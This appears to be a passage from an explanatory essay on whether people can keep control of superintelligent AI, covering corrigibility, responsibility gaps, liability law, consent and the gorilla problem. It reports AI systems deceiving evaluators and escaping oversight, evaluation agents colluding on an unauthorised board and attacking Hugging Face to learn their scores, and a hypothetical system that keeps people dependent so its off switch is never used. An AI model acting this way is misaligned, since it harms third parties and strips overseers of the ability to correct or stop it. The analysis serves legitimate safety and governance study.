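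But the human can only catch a disaster that she recognises as one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the assumption that the human knows the value of the action and the robot does not. That is reasonable if the robot is proposing a holiday. If a superintelligence proposes a new monetary system, nobody knows what it is worth to them, so the machine learns much less from the human's answer.

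Designers also can't solve the problem just by making the machine more uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot ineffective, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a superintelligence would. They also point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

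The machine estimates *p* itself, and its estimate may be wrong. If it really is right more often, people get more of what they want when it ignores them, 9 instead of 8.5 in the bottom row of the table. But if it is 95% confident in actions that are good only 60% of the time, it will still act immediately, and people will get an average of 2 when deference would have given them 5. An overconfident machine therefore stops deferring when people most need it to defer, and from the outside it may look just like a machine with excellent judgement.

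### A disposition to accept correction

A system might instead accept correction without first working out whether its overseer is likely to be right. People often do this. An assistant referee who is sure the referee has made a mistake can say so and still accept the decision. If developers could train an AI to act similarly, its willingness to accept correction would not have to weaken as its judgement improved.

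In 2015 Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues gave this idea a precise form in a paper called *Corrigibility*. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates their five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
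4. Any sub-agents or successors it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. If nobody presses the button, it pursues its ordinary goal as usual.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet, but meeting all of them is hard. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 10 points for a clean house. If its designers give it 12 points for shutting down when its owner presses a button, it has a reason to smash a vase so that the owner will press it. If they give it 8, it has a reason to hide the button. If they give it exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, or to repair the button when it breaks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the 2015 results this way and say the method achieves indifference at best. Their own robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, but only while it expects that the human might correct a mistake.

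A designer could instead rank the robot's aims, so that no amount of cleaning could make up for interfering with the button. This removes the need to balance the points, but someone still has to define "interfering", and the robot still has to learn the ranking through training that its makers only partly control. *Keep The Future Human* reports that even some current systems have deceived their evaluators and tried to escape oversight during evaluations.

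*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It calls corrigibility, meaning that a superintelligence accepts constraints it could overcome, both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical. If the system accepts the constraints because it truly values accepting them, its makers must already have given it the right values, so requiring corrigibility restates the alignment problem without solving it.

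That is fair, but the restated problem might be easier. The makers of a superintelligence would have to get an enormous number of things right at once to align it with everything people care about. If they made it corrigible instead, they would have to get one disposition right, and could then correct other errors as they found them. But that disposition would have to be very reliable, because if it failed, they couldn't correct the system to repair it.

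*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* also considers whether a sufficiently capable system might decide for itself to be corrigible, because human trust and legitimate institutions help it to govern well. This idea has the same weakness as the off-switch game. If the system accepts correction because trust is useful, it has a reason to stop when trust is no longer useful. The ancient Romans sometimes gave a dictator extraordinary powers in an emergency and expected him to give them up afterwards. Such arrangements have tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that kept them stable weakened.

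A system could also make its off switch useless while leaving it intact. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a superintelligence with a correctly specified goal of human welfare. It wouldn't harm people to protect itself, because that would defeat its goal. But if it believes a human veto would never correct a mistake, a veto can only get in its way, so it does better if people are less likely to use one. It can make a veto less likely without hurting anybody, by keeping people comfortable and doing everything they depend on. They may then never want to use the switch, or may be unable to face the consequences of using it. *The Veto Variable* calls the extreme case "a veto preserved in form but never exercisable in force".

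The argument doesn't apply to a system that thinks human decisions can correct its mistakes, or one that values people's ability to decide for its own sake. But it suggests that a working switch, or even a system's perfect record of respecting it, doesn't prove that the makers are still in control.

### Mothers, voters, shareholders and cats

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep a much more intelligent system submissive. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that a baby controlling its mother is the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He suggested that developers try to build something like a maternal instinct into AI.

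A baby influences its mother but doesn't control her. When it cries at three in the morning, she gets up. But control requires the outcome to change when the controller wants something different, and that happens with only some of the things a baby wants. Its mother gives it milk when it wants milk, but if it reaches for a kitchen knife, she takes the knife away even if it screams. She interprets what it wants and decides whether to provide it. The baby also can't understand her plans, change her goals or dismiss her, so it lacks almost everything on Aguirre's list. Aguirre draws the same distinction in the Clearer Thinking interview, where he says that parents try hard to keep their children safe but that nobody thinks the children control their parents.

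Cats are in a similar position. A cat that miaows at a closed door can usually get a person to open it, but the person decides whether the cat has kittens, when it goes to the vet and whether it moves to another city. Cats can live very well under this arrangement because their owners care about them.

Voters have something closer to control. Most of them know far less about epidemiology than the scientists who advise their government, but they can still remove the government, and the next one can appoint different advisers or ignore them. Shareholders can also dismiss a chief executive who understands the business much better than they do. These cases count against Hinton's claim that a mother and her baby are the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, at least if greater expertise counts as greater intelligence.

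However, voters and shareholders have a lot of help. Rival experts tell voters when an adviser is wrong. Auditors examine the company's accounts, and the chief executive wants to keep her salary and avoid prison. The judges, police officers and vote counters who enforce the rules are about as capable as everyone else. Economists study such relationships as principal–agent problems, in which one party has to give another an incentive to act on its behalf. A superintelligence might have no use for a salary, and if it were much more capable than every possible auditor, or if all the auditors were copies of it, people would have lost most of the checks and incentives that make the arrangement work.

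So the examples in which the less capable party really has control depend on a small gap in capability or on outside enforcement. When the gap is very large, as with babies and cats, the weaker party depends on care. Hinton's proposal is best understood as a form of alignment. He could reply that it doesn't matter whether we call it control or alignment as long as the baby survives, and that a mother's care is valuable because the baby doesn't have to enforce it. She also doesn't want to stop caring, even if offered a pill that would let her sleep through the crying.

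The comparison with a mother and baby is less helpful about how to make such a system, because babies do not design their mothers. Maternal care evolved by natural selection over millions of years and still sometimes fails. Developers would have to produce it through training, and they would have no continuing control over the system if they got it wrong. Most children also grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas humans under a maternal superintelligence might never do so. Whether people could be free in that position is a separate question from whether they would be safe.

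### Limiting what people build

Developers can avoid the problem by not building a system they cannot correct. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He rejected an unlimited, highly autonomous system and preferred systems that work within limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis.

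A system that diagnosed disease far better than any doctor but could do little else would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Its narrowness would make it much easier to control. A hospital could compare its diagnoses with later biopsies, leave treatment decisions to doctors, and return to its old methods if the system failed.

Aguirre recommends something similar under the name "Tool AI". In Keep The Future Human's *Executive summary*, he advises against combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. A tool could have one or two of these. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein shapes better than any person can, but does nothing else. In the interview he says that someone who wants an assistant to manage her calendar doesn't need it to be a nuclear physicist and a virologist too. He goes further than Suleyman by asking governments to enforce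 the limit, with hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A cap on running them would also limit their speed, which directly addresses the problem of the slow chief executive.

The limits might not last. Greenberg points out that companies can make more money from AI that combines generality, intelligence and autonomy, and Aguirre agrees that the market alone won't stop them from building it. Generality may also be hard to avoid for some purposes. Aguirre concedes that it would probably be difficult to build a program that writes good poems but can't write essays. And a company could restore much of the autonomy that limited tools lack by connecting several of them, such as one that plans, one that writes code and one that runs experiments, and leaving them to work overnight.

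Suleyman can set limits for Microsoft but not for its competitors. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. He doesn't rule out building more independent systems once people understand how to do it safely, but he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision, rather than the few companies making it now.

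## Who answers for the outcome, and who "us" is

Makers who lose control of a system may still have to answer for what it does. If a man lets an untrained dog off its lead and it bites a child, most of us would hold him responsible, even though he couldn't stop the dog once it was running. But many philosophers think people are responsible only for what they can control. If they are right, the makers of a superintelligence that escaped their control would not be responsible for what it did, and perhaps nobody would answer for the outcome.

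### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines, where responsibility follows control. The manufacturer tells the buyer in an instruction manual what the machine will do, and so passes control of it to the buyer. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects that.

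Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adjusts itself to the traffic it observes. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the system has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The error isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. A mathematician might prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but no one could predict from the proof who will be stranded before then. Matthias describes programmers gradually changing from "coders", who write every instruction, into creators of "software organisms" that they can't fully check.

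His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict or control some of the things it does.
3. So nobody is responsible for those things.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and the law. The agent can't be responsible because it isn't a legal person. Neither the developer nor the user can predict what it will do, even though the user wrote the prompt.

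Society already bears the losses from some accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm. We don't blame her, and society bears the loss. Taxes and insurance spread many other losses in a similar way. But insurance relies on most policyholders being unharmed, so that their premiums can pay for the few who are harmed. If a superintelligence took power from everyone, there would be no unharmed group to pay.

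Philosophers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places Matthias among the "fatalists", who think nobody can close it, and contrasts them with "deflationists", who expect existing institutions to handle it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

### The decision to release

Makers can't choose everything a learning machine does, but they do choose whether to build it and whether to release it. Responsibility could trace back to those choices, as it does to the drunk driver's decision to drink. In a footnote on this reply, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without a proper warning, but he calls that "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell.

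Suppose a company sells a thousand lifts and knows that about three of them will trap somebody each year, but not which three. We can still ask whether three is an acceptable number, whether the company warned its customers and whether it fitted an alarm button. People can be responsible for imposing a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, even though Matthias is right to object that statistics don't guarantee that a machine won't go wrong. The second step of his argument shows only that makers can't foresee the particular act, and they may still foresee the kind of harm very well.

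If a superintelligence caused a catastrophe, its makers could hardly claim that they had not foreseen the possibility, even if they had not foreseen how it would happen. CBS News reports that AI executives have openly acknowledged that the technology could endanger humanity. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%.

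Matthias also thought society couldn't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't manage tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis. That may be true of the machines that run the lifts in a ninety-storey tower. But nobody yet depends on a superintelligence, so its makers can't say they had to release one to keep a service running.

This reply works best when the decision to release the system was bad. It is less helpful if the makers took every reasonable precaution and had good evidence that the system was safe, but were wrong.

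### Answering without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that somebody is responsible even then. He borrows Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. He owes them an account of what happened, and perhaps an apology.

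Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. "Strict" means that it doesn't depend on fault, and "answerability" means that certain people have the right to demand an explanation or justification. He proposes that a person is strictly answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver meets both conditions, since anyone who drives a lorry has to guard against hitting pedestrians.

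Kiener explains why the obligation outlasts the accident with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't manage it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least saying sorry. The lorry driver can't undo the death, and the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

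The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks a person is answerable for harm only if it reflects their judgement. On this view, the driver has no decision to reconsider because he made no error of judgement. Kiener replies that the driver had no opportunity to react when the child ran out, but he had an earlier opportunity to avoid the harm, when he could check his brakes and choose his speed.

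Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply this to AI agents. Suppose the agent that handles the research leader's correspondence sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, though nothing in its record suggested it would. She wasn't reading each message, so she couldn't have caught this one. But she could take precautions whenever she wrote or revised the agent's instructions, so she must answer for the result even if those precautions were faultless.

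In answering, she can justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by admitting a gap in her instructions that she couldn't reasonably have known about. If she can do neither, people may blame her. The colleague whose manuscript leaked is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent did it. So the makers of a superintelligence couldn't avoid answering for it on the grounds that it was too complicated to explain.

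Some people will find this kind of responsibility too easy to satisfy. In a clear case, Kiener thinks it may be enough for the driver to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Strict legal liability goes further, because a careful person may still have to pay compensation. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is a separate question. They also acknowledge that written instructions and regular inspections could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies regulators but changes nothing. Kiener suggests that a fair system of answerability might leave little need for blame, except where an investigation finds fault. But a reckless executive might not mind giving explanations, and would be more careful if he expected to lose his job or go to prison.

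In practice, we might rarely need the idea of answerability without fault to hold the makers of a superintelligence answerable. Baum and colleagues argue that if nobody can properly oversee a system, its use should be postponed. If Aguirre is right that people could not comprehend, redirect or stop a superintelligence, releasing one would itself be a fault, however careful the makers were in other ways.

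### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. In his example, an engineer called Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan each contributed to the crash and each had road safety obligations, so both must answer for it. The testers, the regulators, the designers of the dashboard and the executives may have to answer for it too.

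When more people must answer for an outcome, each person's share does not shrink. If two assassins fire at once and either bullet would have killed the victim, neither is guilty of only half a murder. Kiener borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility is not a pie to be divided. When people only contribute to an outcome, as Carol and Dan did, the size of their contribution may affect how strong their obligation to answer is, but not whether they have one.

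A common excuse in the race to build powerful AI is that if one company had not built the system, a rival would have built it a month later. Kiener discusses a similar case, in which Dan's settings make a car speed up and crash, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have made it speed up if his settings hadn't. Only Dan must answer for the crash, because his settings actually caused it. By the same reasoning, the company that builds the system must answer for it whatever its rivals would have done. It could still cite those rivals in its answer if it can show that its own system was safer than theirs would have been.

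Kiener admits that an abundance of responsibility creates a new difficulty, because we can't hold hundreds of people to account for every accident, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. He suggests that someone suitably placed could volunteer to take responsibility publicly. The others would remain answerable, but turning to the volunteer first would not be unjust. An AI company could make such a declaration before releasing a system. Until someone does, each person can point to somebody else, and to a victim it may look much as if nobody is responsible.

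His second condition also helps to separate two meanings of "us", the people whose work went into the system and the much smaller group who must answer for it. A woman who posted soup recipes on her blog in 2009 may be one of the many millions of people who contributed to a language model, since her recipes may be in its training data. But she had no obligation to guard against what the model might do, and she probably had no idea that anyone would train one on her recipes.

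### Diana and Ernie

If a superintelligence weighs reasons and makes its own decisions, its makers could argue that it should answer for itself, as the forty-year-old embezzler does instead of her parents. Philosophers of free will have long asked whether a being can be responsible for what its creator planned. The best-known recent version of this problem comes from Alfred Mele's book *Free Will and Luck* (2006).

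Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into a person who brings it about, and she assembles that zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. The child, Ernie, grows up sane and thoughtful, with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he considers his options, decides that a certain act is best and does it, and Diana gets her event. Mele's zygote argument then runs as follows:

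1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any normal human being.
3. So if the universe is deterministic, nobody acts freely or is responsible for anything.

Mele is undecided about the first premise. John Martin Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), thinks the story makes it look more plausible than it is. He begins with a couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. Their son Ernie performs the same act thirty years later, and Fischer thinks it makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility that his parents had not wanted a child. He then changes the story in steps. The parents want a child, then a particular sort of child, and finally intend him to perform that very act. At no stage does their intention seem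 to relieve the adult Ernie of responsibility, and Fischer thinks replacing the parents with Diana shouldn't matter either. He concludes only that people who start from John and Mary will be inclined to reach the opposite conclusion from people who start from Diana, and doesn't claim to have proved that Ernie is responsible.

Stephen Kearns, in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2011), asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is determinism, the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If it is Diana's manipulation, Ernie differs from the rest of us, because nobody planned our lives, which casts doubt on the second premise. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, reports that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases don't support the argument either.

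AI systems have real designers, so the question no longer depends on an imagined goddess. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä draw on Mele's work to argue that even a robot with all the usual capacities of a moral agent might not be responsible for its actions, because being engineered would undermine its autonomy. Someone who accepts Fischer's reasoning could answer that the robot's responsibility depends on how it makes decisions now, not on who built it or why.

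We can say something about the makers' responsibility without settling this dispute. Suppose the event Diana wants is a murder. Even if Ernie is fully responsible for it, she chose the victim thirty years earlier and arranged the death, and it would be very strange to excuse her because her plan worked through someone else's free decision. Both would be responsible, as the two assassins are.

AI developers are less culpable than Diana, since they don't know what their system will do and usually hope it will do no harm. In that respect they are closer to John and Mary. Most people wouldn't expect John and Mary to answer for what Ernie does at thirty, so it may seem that developers shouldn't have to answer for their system either.

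Kiener's second condition explains the difference. Parents must guard against what a small child does with matches, but that obligation fades as the child grows up, and by then the law can hold the child to account directly. A company's obligation to guard against what its product does doesn't fade just because the product becomes more capable. If no court could hold a superintelligence to account, its makers would also have nobody to pass their responsibility to.

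### The attack on Hugging Face

A much weaker system has already tested these theories. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

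Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were the likely attackers. It later published a technical report on the incident. It also paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach.

On Matthias's account this could be a responsibility gap, since nobody at OpenAI chose the target or knew about the attack. But OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, so an attack on somebody else's computers was the kind of harm it had to guard against. OpenAI meets both of Kiener's conditions and must answer for the attack even if its precautions were reasonable. Publishing a report is part of answering. Whether the report amounts to a justification, an excuse or neither depends largely on how well OpenAI had isolated the agents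 and why it took a week to recognise them.

The case also shows a limit in the work of Baum and colleagues, who analyse one person supervising an agent and leave aside organisations and groups of interacting agents. Here a company was in charge of hundreds of agents that were communicating without permission. A superintelligence would probably be more like this than like a research leader's secretary.

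### What the law asks of makers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker of a self-adjusting lift that injured somebody could therefore not escape by saying that the lift had taught itself. (The executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.)

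Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left their hands. The directive limits this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update while the product is still within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control in this sense if it can supply updates, which is a much weaker condition than continuing control. The law could therefore treat a company as being in control of a superintelligence that it could not correct, because the company could still send updates even if the system refused to install them.

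Another defence reopens part of the responsibility gap. Unless national law provides otherwise, a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A developer might use this defence if a model misbehaved in circumstances that no known test would have revealed. The directive also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim under it.

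Liability has a further weakness when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. The threat of paying damages therefore reflects at most a hundredth of the risk the company imposes on others. The company would pay nothing if the catastrophe destroyed the courts.

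Some people have proposed making the AI itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Companies are already legal persons, as are some temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so there is no technical obstacle to giving AI the same status. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, agrees that most legal systems could do this, but argues that none should do so at present.

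His main reason is that it could make accountability worse. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured cyclist to sue the car, which owns nothing. A legislature could require the car to carry insurance, but it could require the same of the manufacturer without creating a new legal person. Chesterman prefers to strengthen existing law by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security against possible harm. Computer programs already make contracts on people's behalf, and the law treats the programs' errors as those of the people who use them.

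Legal personality would make more sense if the AI had property to lose and cared about losing it. A superintelligence might meet both conditions, but someone would still need the power to take its property away. Chesterman looks ahead to a time when the question is no longer whether we recognise AI under law, "but whether they will recognize us".

### Whose decision it is

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told his followers in September 2026 that the companies can't control even today's AI. He added that succeeding in controlling it would bring its own danger, a new artificial species "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". In that case, human control of AI would offer most people very little, because they would have no share in it.

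The same small group is deciding whether to build the system at all. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused his former employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His complaint is partly about the size of the risk, but also about whose lives the companies are risking. People may choose to risk their own lives, but most of those whose lives would depend on a superintelligence have not agreed to the risk.

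One argument for consent is that people who want to expose others to a serious risk of death need their agreement, or at least permission from an institution that legitimately acts for them. On this argument, building a superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk, so companies should not build one until humanity has agreed. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement similarly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". Even a system that scientists considered safe would therefore need public support.

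A company might answer that it is free to make what it likes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers this reply in a thought experiment about a company, OpenMind, that creates an AI called Emma. Parents can appeal to personal freedom when they decide to have a child, and raising children is an important part of many people's lives. OpenMind's freedom to create Emma doesn't have the same moral support, because OpenMind isn't a being whose life could go better or worse, and it acknowledges that creating her would endanger humanity. The comparison is fair. The people who work at OpenMind have lives and ambitions of their own, but an ambition doesn't usually entitle anyone to endanger strangers.

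A better objection is that we impose risks on one another all the time. Someone who drives to the supermarket puts pedestrians in slight danger without asking them, and daily life would be unworkable if he had to ask. But his risk is tiny, most people benefit from a similar freedom, and an elected legislature has set the speed limit. If Hubinger's estimate is right, AI exposes everyone alive to a more than 10% risk of death within ten years. A medical trial with that risk would need written consent from each participant. Sceptics can reply that the estimate is far too high. The case for requiring companies to get consent therefore depends partly on how large the risk is.

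Individual consent is also impossible on this scale. If everyone had to agree, any one of eight billion people could block the project or a ban on it. So the demand has to be for collective permission, and it is unclear who could give it. The US Congress could pass the ban that Sanders and Casar propose, or decide to let the companies continue, but it represents only about 4% of the world's population. A treaty would cover many more people, though some of the governments that signed it would not have asked their citizens.

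Public opinion can help, but surveys are a poor substitute for a decision because the answers can depend on the wording. The same people may say no when asked whether companies should build superintelligence before anyone has shown it to be safe, and yes when asked whether they should build a machine that could cure cancer. Using a chatbot doesn't count as agreement either. A student who asks one to explain photosynthesis has accepted that product, but not whatever the company plans to build with her subscription money.

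Some supporters of rapid development apply the same argument to delay. A man with an incurable disease might complain that nobody asked him before delaying the machine that could have saved him. His complaint deserves a serious answer, since delay would have victims too. However, narrower systems might find the cure without the same danger to everyone else. A decision to wait is also easier to reverse. If humanity later decides that it was too cautious, it can still build the system, but once a company has built a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, a vote against it would have no effect.

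## What intelligence gave humans, and how losing first place could cost them control

Gorillas had no say in the arrival of humans, and they have none in what humans now do with their forests. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the worry that people would end up in the same position if machines became much more intelligent than they are. The argument has three premises:

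1. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas.
2. Because of this, what happens to gorillas depends on what humans decide.
3. A superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence about as clearly as humans exceed gorillas.

The conclusion is that humans' fate would depend on the superintelligence's decisions. This follows only if intelligence would give machines the kind of control it gave humans, and if humans have no more protection from machines than gorillas have from humans.

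Some critics reject the comparison. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people aren't smarter than chimpanzees either, yet chimpanzees "survive only because we deign to allow it". Russell thinks the risks to humans are serious but can be overcome, and that developers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective.

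### How far humans dominate

In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that wild land mammals on Earth weigh about 20 million tonnes in total. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million, so together they outweigh wild land mammals by about fifty to one. Critics proposed another method that gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 wild species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answer in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85% of this mass comes from ten species, and that the method implies far more animals than most scientists think exist. Even if the true total were 55 million tonnes, the ratio would be more than eighteen to one.

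Movement shows a similar pattern. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* reports that people move more than all land animals combined, measured as each group's mass multiplied by the distance it travels. The estimate for wild land animals is uncertain by a factor of about three.

Comparisons with prehistory are less reliable. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* discusses a widely cited estimate that the total weight of large land mammals, including people and livestock, is now 4.5 times what it was before the extinctions of the last ice age. According to the paper, the media and campaign groups have largely ignored how uncertain the prehistoric figure is.

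Weight is also a poor measure of control, since livestock outweigh people but don't control them. The gorillas are better evidence. Most are western lowland gorillas, of which roughly 300,000 remain, and hunting, disease and the loss of forest are reducing their numbers. Mountain gorillas are much rarer but have been recovering. A census in 1981 found about 250 in the Virunga mountains of central Africa, and another in 2015–16 found 604. The most recent published counts, which include a separate population centred on Bwindi in Uganda, total 1,063. Rangers remove snares, vets treat sick animals, and tourists pay to see the gorillas.

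This recovery supports Russell's second premise as much as the decline does, because the gorillas could do nothing if the tourists stopped coming and the governments stopped paying the rangers. But it also shows that a more intelligent species can decide to protect a weaker one, so dependence need not mean extinction.

### Brains or culture

The second premise also claims that gorillas depend on humans *because* humans are more intelligent, and the history of our species makes this less obvious than it sounds. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, with brains roughly as large as ours. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, when there were probably a few million people in the world. For some 96% of their history, then, humans had large brains but nothing like their present dominance. (They weren't harmless, since many large animals died out soon after people reached new continents.)

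The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture made the difference. People copy skills from one another, improve them a little and pass them on, until a group has methods that no member could have invented alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They had the same kind of brain as the local Yandruwandha people but had not learned how the Yandruwandha made nardoo, a local fern, safe to eat. Both men ate it and died. A companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

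A group can also lose what it has learned. Henrich describes an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and went without both for decades, until Inuit from Baffin Island taught the skills again.

Intelligence still matters in this account, because culture needs brains that are good at learning from other people. A gorilla in a library would learn very little. But humans' advantage comes more from many people sharing what they know over a long time than from how clever any one of them is.

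The two accounts suggest different worries about AI. If individual brainpower gave humans their position, one system far cleverer than any person might be enough to take it from them. If culture did, a brilliant system would also need knowledge, tools and others to work with, as Burke and Wills did in the desert.

The cultural account is less reassuring than it first seems, because AI systems train on text that already contains much of the culture humans took thousands of years to build. Copies of a system can also share results quickly, as Anthropic's agents did on their forum. But some practical knowledge was never written down, and a superintelligence would have to outdo a civilisation of eight billion people rather than a single clever human.

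### What cleverness adds to discovery

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, the paper that recommends chokepoints, Hendrik Luuk tries to separate what intelligence contributes from what accumulated knowledge contributes. He points out that Archimedes, one of the most brilliant people in history, could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the two thousand years of mathematics and measurements that came after him. A superintelligence would likewise start with the knowledge of its time and have to run experiments to get more.

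In Luuk's model, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time, and a share *r* of the available hypotheses is useful. An agent with skill *h* picks a useful one directly with probability *h*. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of success on each test is therefore *h* + (1 − *h*)*r*. If a second agent has a lower skill, *l*, the first makes discoveries faster by a factor of:

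*M* = (*h* + (1 − *h*)*r*) / (*l* + (1 − *l*)*r*)

Suppose two laboratories are looking for better battery materials, with skills of 0.9 and 0.1, and each test takes a month. If one candidate in ten is useful, *M* is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. The better laboratory makes a discovery every 1.1 months on average, and the other every 5.3 months. If half the candidates are useful, *M* is only about 1.7, because even the less skilled laboratory often succeeds by chance. As useful candidates become rarer, *M* rises towards *h*/*l*, which is 9 here, but never exceeds it.

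The better laboratory also can't make more than one discovery a month, however clever it is. Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who expects a superintelligence to race ahead. In his simulation, adding useless hypotheses raised the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 times to 7.5 times, but only because the ordinary agent lost far more time on dead ends. The superintelligent agent itself took 13 steps instead of 12.

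The limit of 9 applies only if the weaker agent has a skill of 0.1, and nobody knows where people would fall on this scale. If they picked useful ideas directly only one time in a hundred, the limit would be 90. Luuk's simulations with much weaker agents produced advantages of more than 80. A gorilla's skill at designing batteries is close to zero, so the formula puts almost no limit on a stronger agent's advantage over it.

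The model also assumes that a test takes the same time whoever designs it, although a cleverer laboratory might find a quicker test. In purely digital work, such as searching for weaknesses in software, a test may take a fraction of a second. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish in Luuk's physical setting, but only 9.4 in his digital one. Luuk accepts that digital work is an exception and recommends that important digital actions also require something physical, such as a key or a second person's approval.

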